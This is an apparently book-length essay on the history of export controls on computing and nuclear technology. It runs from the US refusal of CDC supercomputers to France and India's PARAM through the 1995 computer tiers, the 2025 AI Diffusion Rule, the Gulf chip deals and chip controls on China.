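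Historians disagree about when Washington refused the CDC 6600. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal to May 1965, while Beltran and Griset (2006), in *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique*, date it to May 1966, two months after France announced that it was leaving NATO's integrated command. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise under which Washington lifted the embargo on the CEA's civilian work but kept it on the weapons division.

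A compromise like this is hard to police, because a computer bought for reactor research can also run weapons calculations. According to Mounier-Kuhn, France had 148 large computers by 1969, more than any country except the United States, including seven from Control Data's 6000 series. American officials would have struggled to know what each of these machines was calculating.

### Plan Calcul

In July 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a national computer industry. It put Robert Galley, who had worked on France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in charge. It also arranged for several French firms to merge into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and founded a research institute, IRIA, which opened in January 1967 and is now called Inria.

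Beltran and Griset give equal weight to two causes of Plan Calcul. One was Washington's refusal to license the CDC 6600 for export, which inflamed French opinion. The other was the decline of Bull, which could no longer compete with IBM and came under the control of the American company General Electric in 1964. People often describe the plan as the French answer to the embargo, but American dominance of the industry alarmed French officials, and would have done so even if Washington had approved every licence.

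Sources disagree on whether Washington refused the CDC 6600 in May 1965 or May 1966. The archival notes to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's own records, cite a government paper on Bull from January 1964 and several reports on the computer industry from 1965. A refusal in May 1965 would have come before most of those reports and may have prompted some of them, whereas by May 1966 French planning was already well advanced.

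Plan Calcul did not replace the machines that Washington had refused, although the embargo helped the programme's supporters make their case. A government trying to replace the CDC 6600 would have begun with a very powerful scientific computer. Mounier-Kuhn describes a programme aimed at mid-range machines for business and administration, with only vague plans for a large one called the P4. CII's Iris 80 was roughly equal to an IBM 360/60, far below what the nuclear scientists wanted, and its earlier 10070 was of American origin, according to PATSTEC, a French programme that preserves scientific equipment. The CEA got its CDC 6600 by waiting for Washington to license one.

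France spent heavily on CII, which depended on state money and orders. *Plan Calcul* finds that the government had hoped to avoid running the industry itself but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1976 the government merged CII with the French arm of the American company Honeywell, which had taken over General Electric's share of Bull. Inria lasted longer and became one of Europe's leading centres for computer science.

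The weapons division got French supercomputers much later. Its first machine for simulating weapons without tests came from the American company HP in 2001, and the next came from the French company Bull in 2005, according to the CEA. Since December 2021 it has used a machine from Atos, the French group that bought Bull in 2014, according to the CEA's *Defence computing facilities*. That machine runs on processors from the American firm AMD.

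### Whether the embargo delayed the hydrogen bomb

France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first nuclear test. The same step had taken the United States a little over seven years, Britain and the Soviet Union between four and five, and China less than three. Because Washington had refused France a large computer, the embargo looks like an obvious explanation for the delay.

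Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, blame the French government instead. Pierre Billaud directed the Limeil laboratory from 1962 to 1966. He and Journé write that the defence ministry refused for years to fund research on a hydrogen bomb because it wanted simpler weapons sooner and worried about the cost. President de Gaulle accepted these priorities until he realised that China might get the hydrogen bomb first. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.

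The scientists also lacked the essential idea of how to compress the fusion fuel before heating it. One of them, Michel Carayol, worked this out in April 1967, but his superiors paid little attention until a British scientist hinted in September that they should look for something simpler. Billaud thinks the hint saved a month or two. The French had found and confirmed the design before the CEA's civilian side acquired its CDC 6600 in October.

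Computing time did cause one quarrel. In June 1965 the head of Limeil's fusion group wanted all the laboratory's available computing power for a new program, which he thought was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud thought the difficulty was conceptual, so he refused and removed him. A second large computer might have let both men have their way, so the embargo may have delayed the laboratory somewhat at this stage. Billaud had a reason to play down the importance of computers, since he had refused the request. But the embargo would also have given him a convenient excuse, and he does not use it. He notes that his team had powerful American computers, which the Americans had lacked in the late 1940s.

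### An exception for Paris

President Nixon was more relaxed than Johnson about the French bomb. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how he opened the way to American help for the programme. This policy stayed secret until the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed it in 1989. But the ban on computers for French weapons work remained in force.

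In 1975 American officials were at odds over selling France a CDC 7600 computer, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained to Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. The year before, Kissinger had told the French that he would consider a request for one sympathetically, and they had ordered it. IBM found out and complained, because officials had always told it that such sales were forbidden. The licensing officials also balked, since NSAM 294 and the Debré–Fowler letters still applied. Fowler had claimed in the 1960s that the Limited Test Ban Treaty could also be read as forbidding the sale of computers for French weapons work, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for this.

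In the same memorandum they asked Kissinger to let the Pentagon expose French warhead materials to an American nuclear test in Nevada without telling the French. He agreed, but declined to ask the president to approve the computer. By then, American officials were helping France with missiles but still refusing it a computer for designing the warheads.

By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that the French programme was too advanced for a refusal to achieve much. Refusing might slow the work somewhat and would force the French to combine several less powerful American computers they already owned. He weighed this against the insult to an ally and the risk to French military cooperation. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

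Kissinger also hoped that approving the sale would make France more willing to tighten the rules on exporting reprocessing plants like those it had agreed to sell to South Korea and Pakistan. He was proposing to let an existing nuclear power have a computer in order to keep plutonium from countries that might become nuclear powers. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that a single computer would change the French position significantly.

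### India's test and the suppliers' group

The rules that Kissinger wanted to tighten were a response to India's explosion of a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India described the test as a peaceful experiment. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Canada regarded the test as a breach of trust and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

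India's nuclear test showed how far a country could get with civilian imports, but any supplier that tightened its terms alone risked losing sales to others. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common terms. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members keep a list of nuclear materials and equipment, and agree to sell them only if the buyer accepts inspections of what it receives, promises not to use it in an explosive, and asks permission before passing it on. They also agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences. French participation was especially useful because France did not join the NPT until 1992.

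After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme that had relied heavily on imported industrial goods. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a list of such goods to its guidelines. Its members also agreed to sell nuclear items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if inspectors could see all their nuclear activities. India, which kept some of its plants closed to inspectors, could no longer buy reactors or fuel from most of the world.

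### Fuel for Tarapur and reactors without Canada

The United States had tightened its own rules much earlier. General Electric had built two enriched-uranium reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and Washington had agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel for thirty years. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not allow inspections of all their nuclear plants, after a short grace period for existing customers. Carter approved another shipment for Tarapur in 1980 against the advice of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate allowed it by two votes. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and Carter wanted better relations with India.

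In 1982 President Reagan and the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. This let Washington enforce its law without shutting down the reactors at Tarapur, and inspectors stayed there. Indian officials had suggested that if the United States broke its contract, India would be free to reprocess the used American fuel, so after a complete cut-off Washington could have lost control over the plutonium in that fuel. China and Russia later sold India fuel for the same reactors. The American cut-off therefore caused India years of uncertainty but little lasting damage.

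Losing Canada's help harmed the programme more. Canadian engineers had been helping to build a second power reactor in Rajasthan, which India had to finish alone and completed in 1981. Indian engineers then developed the Canadian design and built a series of reactors, mostly of about 220 megawatts, while other countries were building reactors four times that size. The government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. The embargo contributed to the shortfall, but so did shortages of money and poor planning.

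The embargo also left India with an industry that could design and build reactors and make the heavy water they needed. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the Indian programme, had aimed at self-sufficiency since the 1950s, long before the embargo made it necessary. The embargo also reduced what outsiders could see of the programme, because India did not have to admit inspectors to reactors it had built with its own equipment and fuelled with its own uranium.

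### The Cray and PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the fastest computers then on sale, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials feared that it would help Indian scientists design warheads and missiles. In 1987 the Reagan administration instead offered the X-MP/14, which had one processor rather than two, for weather forecasting in Delhi, a purpose that American officials could more easily check. Washington sold India the computer on conditions that restricted its use, though Indians often remember the episode as a flat refusal.

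In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune. It gave the centre's director, Vijay Bhatkar, about 300 million rupees (some $20 million at the time) and three years to build an Indian supercomputer. His team introduced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. It divided work among as many as 256 cheap processors, while the Cray in Delhi relied on one very fast one. The largest PARAM had a higher theoretical speed than the Cray, but it reached only a fraction of that speed in practice, because programmers had to split each problem into parts and the processors spent much of their time exchanging results.

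PARAM is better evidence than Plan Calcul that denying a country computers causes it to build its own. The Indian government founded C-DAC soon after it failed to get the computer it wanted, and gave it the job of building a replacement. But Indian engineers were already working on parallel computers. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had a small one, Flosolver, running in 1986, before Washington had decided on India's request for a Cray.

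India also needed parts that it did not make. The PARAM 8000 used transputers, processors designed to work together in large numbers, from the British company Inmos. Washington had given India a reason to build the machine, but India could do so within three years because the processors were on the open market. If the United States had persuaded Britain to withhold them, C-DAC would have had to start by making processors, which is slower and far more expensive. Chinese chipmakers today are much closer to that position than to the one India was in.

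India never closed that gap. C-DAC moved to American processors from Sun Microsystems in the 1990s, and its PARAM Siddhi-AI, installed in 2020, uses Nvidia chips. The centre has trained many engineers and developed software for Indian scripts, but it did not give India an independent supply of hardware. Some Indians credit PARAM with persuading Washington to relax its restrictions, but the United States was also easing its rules for many other countries in the 1990s, including through the country tiers it introduced in 1995, because ordinary processors were becoming too fast for the old limits to make sense.

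### The tests of 1998

India's decisions about testing depended much more on who was prime minister than on what computers it had. Indian weapons scientists had been asking for permission to test again since the early 1980s, before the dispute over the Cray. In late 1995 Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao's government prepared a test at Pokhran. American satellites detected the work, Washington urged him not to go ahead, and he held off. The next government to attempt it, led by Atal Bihari Vajpayee, hid its preparations from the satellites and tested five devices in May 1998. If American pressure stopped Rao, it delayed testing by about two and a half years, longer than any delay that can be traced to the refusal of a computer.

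The hydrogen bomb is a possible exception. India announced that one of the 1998 devices was thermonuclear, but many foreign seismologists thought the explosion was too small. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior defence scientist who had helped run the tests, said publicly that this device had underperformed, and the government's nuclear scientists denied it. Better computers would have been most valuable for this kind of weapon. But no public evidence connects the disputed result to the Cray decision, and India's weapons laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, had been building its own parallel computers since the early 1990s.

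### Haves and have-nots

In 1965, before it had a bomb, India argued at the United Nations that any nuclear treaty should place balanced obligations on countries with and without nuclear weapons. Under the NPT's cut-off date, China, which had first tested a bomb in 1964, counted as a nuclear-weapon state, but India could not, whatever it did afterwards. The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 made this division permanent.

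In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister at the end of that year, published an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the nuclear powers and their allies relied on nuclear deterrence for their security, so they could not reasonably tell India that deterrence was illegitimate. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and no one had promised to defend it. Indian officials objected to export controls on similar grounds. They argued that the controls extended the division between nuclear powers and other countries from weapons to reactor fuel and computers, which a developing country needed for other purposes.

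Defenders of the regime can concede most of this and still answer that a treaty that accepted each new nuclear power would have restrained none of them, and that any cut-off date would have excluded someone. They can also point to Argentina and Brazil, which once made the same complaint as India. Both countries refused for years to join the treaty, and both learned to enrich uranium. They opened their plants to inspectors in the early 1990s, and Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The end of military rule and better relations between the two countries had much to do with this change, but the treaty's unequal terms did not keep them out permanently.

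This answer shows that the regime limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but that does not make the regime fair. India's position has weakened since its 1998 nuclear tests for a different reason. Before the tests, it presented itself as a critic of the whole division between recognised nuclear powers and other states, and in 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2010. Since the tests, India has kept calling for disarmament, but its main diplomatic effort has been to gain the privileges of a recognised nuclear power.

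### The exemption of 2008

India obtained many of them from the United States. In July 2005 George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that Washington would seek to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India. Congress changed American law the following year. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors, including some still under construction, to international inspectors, and to continue its voluntary halt to testing. It did not have to join the NPT or give up any weapons.

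The Nuclear Suppliers Group still had to agree, and it decides by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted stricter conditions, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from its rule requiring inspections of all nuclear activities.

India's reactors had been running at about half their capacity for lack of uranium. As imports arrived from France, Russia and Kazakhstan, they reached nearly 80 per cent within a few years, which gives some idea of how much electricity India had lost to the fuel embargo. The embargo was imposed after 1974, but its effect on the electricity supply was still growing three decades later because India's mines were poor and it had built more reactors. The weapons programme went ahead because it needed far less uranium.

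Bush's officials wanted India as a counterweight to China and hoped to sell it American reactors. As when it overlooked Pakistan's programme in the 1980s, Washington relaxed its nuclear rules for a country it needed against a rival. But India already had the bomb in 2005, so there was less to prevent, and the agreement put more of its reactors under inspection. Critics said it rewarded India for staying out of the treaty and let the country use imported uranium in its power stations while saving its own for weapons.

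China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 allowed this. India applied to join the group in 2016. China has blocked the application, arguing that the members should first agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty, including Pakistan.

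## Ranking countries by access to computing: 1995 and 2025

U.S. officials kept computers from French and Indian weapons scientists by deciding on one sale at a time. Twice since the Cold War, they have instead sorted every country into ranked groups and set how much computing each group could buy without permission. President Clinton announced the first ranking in October 1995, and the Biden administration issued the second in January 2025, a week before Biden left office.

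### The four groups of 1995

Clinton's officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a calculated peak speed. For scale, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The limits in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) were well above that. The agency, which is now BIS, put them into effect in January 1996:

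| Group | Countries | What exporters could ship without an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Computers of any speed |
| Tier 2 | Most of Latin America and south-east Asia, South Korea, Taiwan, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| Tier 3 | China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military and weapons-related ones |
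| Tier 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Essentially nothing |

Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on open sale worldwide within two years, so they saw little point in a lower limit for civilian buyers. They thought machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses. *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists six criteria for ranking countries, including evidence of weapons programmes, membership of nonproliferation agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls and its general relations with Washington.

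The controls were meant mainly to stop the spread of advanced weapons, though the government also wanted to spare American computer makers needless paperwork. It studied how particular countries might use the machines only after it had raised the limits. A June 1998 Department of Energy study concluded that a new nuclear state would build only simple bombs, for which a personal computer was enough. Faster machines mattered more to countries that already had data from nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing, and India and Pakistan could use such machines better after their own tests that May. The controls could therefore slow improvements to an existing arsenal but do little to prevent a first bomb.

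The 1995 rules were also hard to enforce. In the third group, an exporter had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is difficult in China, where many state companies have ties to the army. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for the American company Sun Microsystems sold a computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, which later sent it back. An IBM subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million over 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American inspectors could visit some buyers, but they could confirm only that the computer was still there. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told the GAO that a buyer could easily hide how it was using the computer.

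### Why the limits kept rising

In 1992 a computer needed a licence if it exceeded 195 MTOPS. Ten years later the limit for China, India and Russia was almost a thousand times higher:

| Decision | Limit for civilian buyers in the third group (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

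Intel's Itanium processor reportedly prompted the last of these increases. One Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server contained 32 of them. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have applied to many ordinary office machines.

The limits also applied to each computer separately and did not cap how many a country could buy. Engineers were learning to link cheap computers into clusters to work on one problem, as C-DAC had done with processors in India. A buyer could therefore build a fast system from machines that each fell below the limit. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) gave clustering as a reason for raising the limit to 85,000.

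The GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether the government had to loosen its export controls. The GAO found that American companies dominated the world market and that their few competitors, in Japan, Germany and Britain, faced similar controls. India's PARAM, which American officials rated at about 2,000 MTOPS without being allowed to test it, was no substitute for American machines. Commerce replied that computers had become too common to track, whoever made them. The GAO was right about the suppliers in 1998, but the technology was developing as Commerce said, and the GAO's own *Export Controls* (2000) judged the system ineffective. In January 2001 Clinton merged the first two groups of countries and said he favoured ending the controls on fast computers, but a 1997 law prevented him from doing so.

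### The three groups of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, though companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS justified controlling advanced AI worldwide on the grounds that it might help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and that governments could use it for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also cited the 2018 export control law's emphasis on American technological leadership.

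The first group contained the United States and 18 others. Ten were members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), and the rest were Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there could import advanced chips with few restrictions. The third group, which could buy almost none of these chips, consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The other countries, about 150, were in the second group.

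A comparison with 1995 shows how far the ranking had moved away from nuclear worries:

| Countries | Group in 1995 (of four) | Group in 2025 (of three) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | 2 | 1 |
| Portugal, Greece, Austria, Switzerland, Mexico | 1 | 2 |
| Poland, Hungary, Singapore | 2 | 2 |
| India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 3 | 2 |

South Korea and Taiwan, both of which once tried to build nuclear weapons, now make the chips and memory on which Nvidia depends. Portugal and Greece are NATO allies with no history of seeking nuclear weapons, so the old criteria do not explain their demotion.

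### What a country could buy

From 2025 to 2027, each country in the second group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million. The allowance could double if its government made security commitments to Washington, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the basic allowance was about 49,900 chips, less than a fifth of what the largest data centre held in late 2025. Because the cap counted performance and not chips, it allowed fewer of the newer models. Fewer than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 40,000 TPP each, would have used it up.

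This was still enough to train a powerful model. The rule's threshold for a frontier model was 10²⁶ operations of training. An H200 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so 49,900 of them would need about 23 days at full speed, or around two months at the 40 per cent or so that real training runs achieve. But a country would have had to put its whole allowance into one project. If the computing used at the frontier had kept increasing by a factor of 4.2 a year, it would also have grown more than seventyfold over the three years. Under the cap, Poland or India could have matched the leading models of early 2025, but not those of 2027.

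BIS had learned from the clusters of the 1990s. It counted every chip in the country towards one total, so a buyer gained nothing by ordering many weaker ones. It also left several ways to exceed the total:

| Route | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Most buyers outside the embargoed countries | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, outside the cap |
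| National authorisation | Companies based anywhere except the embargoed countries | Data centres in named countries, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 chips in each |
| Universal authorisation | Companies based in the first group | Data centres in most of the world, with at least 75 per cent of the company's AI computing in the first group and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country |

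Companies using either kind of authorisation had to meet security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on owners, staff and suppliers, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding standard for cloud services that hold the American government's sensitive unclassified data. Chips that these companies installed did not count towards the host country's cap.

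Together these terms favoured American ownership. If a Polish company wanted 60,000 H200s of its own, it needed Washington to grant it an authorisation or raise Poland's allowance. Microsoft could install the same number in Poland under a universal authorisation, which it was well placed to get, and rent them to Polish customers. Washington had similarly sold fuel to its nuclear partners so that they would not enrich their own uranium.

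### Controlling the weights

BIS also required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, because a cap on chips would have achieved less if developers could send their best models abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that BIS added a new foreign direct product rule, which extended American control to weights that companies produced abroad with controlled American chips. Companies from the first group could mostly exchange weights without a licence if they kept them secure.

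The control exempted models with published weights and closed models trained with less computing than the largest open one. If an open model exceeded the threshold for closed models, the threshold would rise automatically, much as the old MTOPS limits had risen as desktop computers got faster. The control did not bind China, where companies were already publishing strong open models.

### Allies in the second group

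Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second group. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, issued a joint statement of concern, calling the union "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely. A company could buy H200s in Germany without limit but needed American permission to move them to Poland.

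The Polish government protested too. Poland spends a larger share of its income on defence than almost any other NATO member and hosts about 10,000 American troops, yet it now ranked below Ireland, which is not in NATO. Switzerland, home to one of Europe's largest AI supercomputers, asked Washington for an explanation.

Few of these countries were close to the cap. India announced in the same month that it would assemble about 18,000 AI chips for its national programme, well under half of its allowance. The status implied by a cap may have hurt these countries more than the limit on chips. Weeks before the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment had reported an industry source's warning that national caps would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each government. BIS then published a running tally of each country's use on its website.

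American technology companies objected just as strongly. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed it out without proper consultation, days before a change of president. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates towards Chinese suppliers. He wanted Trump to drop the caps but keep the security standards, which Microsoft could meet more easily than smaller rivals.

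Anthropic, an American AI developer, supported the rule and wanted to tighten it by lowering the number of chips that buyers could import without a licence. Each company's position matched its interests, since Nvidia earns money when more countries buy chips, while Anthropic competes for chips and would gain if rivals abroad had fewer. Smith's warning about China was premature, because Chinese companies could not yet make enough advanced chips for their own country and had few to export in 2025.

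### Was this inhibition?

If BIS had worried only about chips leaking to China, it could have relied on security conditions and inspections. A limit on the total computing a friendly country could own, even if every chip was secure, fits Gavin's idea better. So does the rule's requirement that American companies with a universal authorisation keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States, which had little to do with smuggling but would have kept the most powerful data centres on American soil.

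But inhibition also requires persistence. American presidents of both parties pursued nuclear restraint for decades, though unevenly, while the Diffusion Rule was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. BIS formally rescinded it eighteen months later, in a new rule released on 16 November 2026 mainly to license overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists the tiers and the controls on weights among the parts that BIS removed.

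### Three strategies for exporting AI

The Carnegie analysis describes three positions in the American debate, which it calls control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control would keep advanced AI among close allies, while supporters of diffusion would spread American systems quickly. Despite its name, the Diffusion Rule was closer to the control position. Supporters of leverage would sell to most countries in return for concessions, which could be narrow, such as better security in data centres, or broad, such as an end to military exercises with China.

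The first two camps disagree largely about how fast AI will improve. If a decisive breakthrough is a few years away, delaying other countries even briefly could be valuable, and a data centre in a half-friendly country is a risk because that country's government could seize it or steal from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a 2024 memo that circulated widely in Washington. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did, a country whose products everyone uses will gain more than one that guards its products. Carnegie's researchers cite Britain's attempts to keep its textile machinery from foreigners during the Industrial Revolution, which mostly cost British manufacturers sales.

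Biden's rule combined control with some leverage, since governments could earn a larger allowance. Trump has combined diffusion with much more leverage, bargaining with one government at a time.

### The Gulf deals

Trump was in Riyadh on the day his officials abandoned the rule. Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, as the first part of a much larger order. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a data-centre complex that would eventually draw five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and American companies would run much of it. In return, the Emiratis promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

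Press reports said that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. At about 40,000 TPP each, G42's share would have been four billion TPP a year, five times what Biden's rule had allotted to the whole country for three years. The chips moved more slowly than that, as officials argued over security and waited for the promised investment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42 and Humain, still more than the old cap would have permitted, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements.

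The Gulf states had already changed course to get American chips. The Emirati company G42 agreed to sell its Chinese holdings and remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Saudi Arabia kept more options open, and one of its funds joined a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Both governments had a lot of money and spare energy to offer, while Poland had neither on that scale. Since July 2026 the Emirates have had even better terms. Most sales there need a licence, which officials presume they will approve, but some named buyers are exempt.

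### Selling American AI

The other replacement for the rule is a programme to promote exports. Its aim, set out in Trump's July 2025 order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is to secure America's "continued technological dominance". Companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications to sell abroad. Approved packages can receive federal support, and the Commerce Department connects American sellers with "trusted foreign buyers", according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

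The Department of Commerce launched the programme in October 2025 with so few details that one industry source called the start "extremely underwhelming" (PYMNTS). It accepted proposals from April to June 2026 and planned to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete application (Department of Commerce, 2026).

Trump's aim of dominance is close to Biden's aim of leadership, but Trump pursues it by selling technology that Biden's officials rationed. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American chips and models has less reason to buy Chinese ones or to develop its own. The United States hoped for a similar effect when it sold reactors and fuel in the 1950s.

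### The precedent of Atoms for Peace

Until 1954, American law forbade almost all sharing of nuclear technology. Eisenhower proposed a different approach, called Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations in December 1953, and Congress changed the law the following year. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries. A typical partner received a small research reactor, fuel for it, and training for its scientists. In return it promised not to use any of this for weapons and agreed to inspections. American officials carried out the inspections at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower had proposed in his speech, gradually took over. Washington also hoped to win friends before the Soviet Union could offer reactors of its own.

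Trump's exports have a similar purpose, but Washington supervises different things. Inspectors under Atoms for Peace checked that the partner itself was not making a bomb. In the Gulf, American officials emphasise conditions meant to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands. They are less concerned with what the Emiratis might build for themselves, which Biden's cap addressed.

Computing is also harder to supervise than fuel. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and if some is missing, they have evidence of cheating. A data centre keeps no such physical record of the models it has trained, which is the problem the GAO's auditors met when they asked what inspectors could learn from visiting a supercomputer. American companies can partly make up for this if they own and run the data centres, because they can see who their customers are. They rarely had that kind of control over the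 research reactors, which belonged to the host countries.

A supplier can cut off a reactor by withholding fuel, though India's experience at Tarapur suggests that other suppliers may step in. Installed chips need no fuel, but they fall behind within a few years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. Washington will have this leverage only as long as no one else sells chips that are nearly as good.

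Atoms for Peace also shows that a partner's intentions can change. In 1967 the United States supplied a research reactor to Iran, then a close ally, and lost its influence there in the revolution of 1979. American scientists had published reprocessing methods in the 1950s. By the time India's test prompted Washington to tighten controls on nuclear exports, the reactors and the trained scientists were already abroad.

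## Chip controls on China: restraining a rival

American controls on AI chips began with China, the United States' strongest rival. Since October 2022, Washington has banned the sale of several generations of chips there, reversed one of the bans, and agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### How the ban grew

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered only chips that exceeded both a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because a training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must keep swapping results. Nvidia soon designed the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100 but less than half its exchange speed, and legally sold it to China.

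In October 2023 BIS dropped the exchange-speed test, which closed the Chinese market to the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's, but faster memory. The H20 was therefore poor at training models and good at running them. In December 2024 BIS also restricted sales of fast memory sold separately from AI chips, because Chinese companies needed foreign memory to finish their own AI chips.

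The 2022 rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar limits in 2023. The Dutch government had already kept ASML, a Dutch company, from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Washington has changed these equipment controls much less than its policy on chips.

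In 2022 BIS justified the controls by saying that China could use advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had gone further three weeks earlier. He said the United States could no longer settle for a lead of a couple of generations in such technologies and should keep "as large of a lead as possible". This aim would justify restricting a chip even if the Chinese army had no use for it.

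### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 Trump's officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The ban lasted three months. Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods that April, and China had responded by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for car motors and missiles. Some car makers had to stop production lines. In June the two governments agreed that China would resume exporting the magnets, and in July Washington said it would license the H20.

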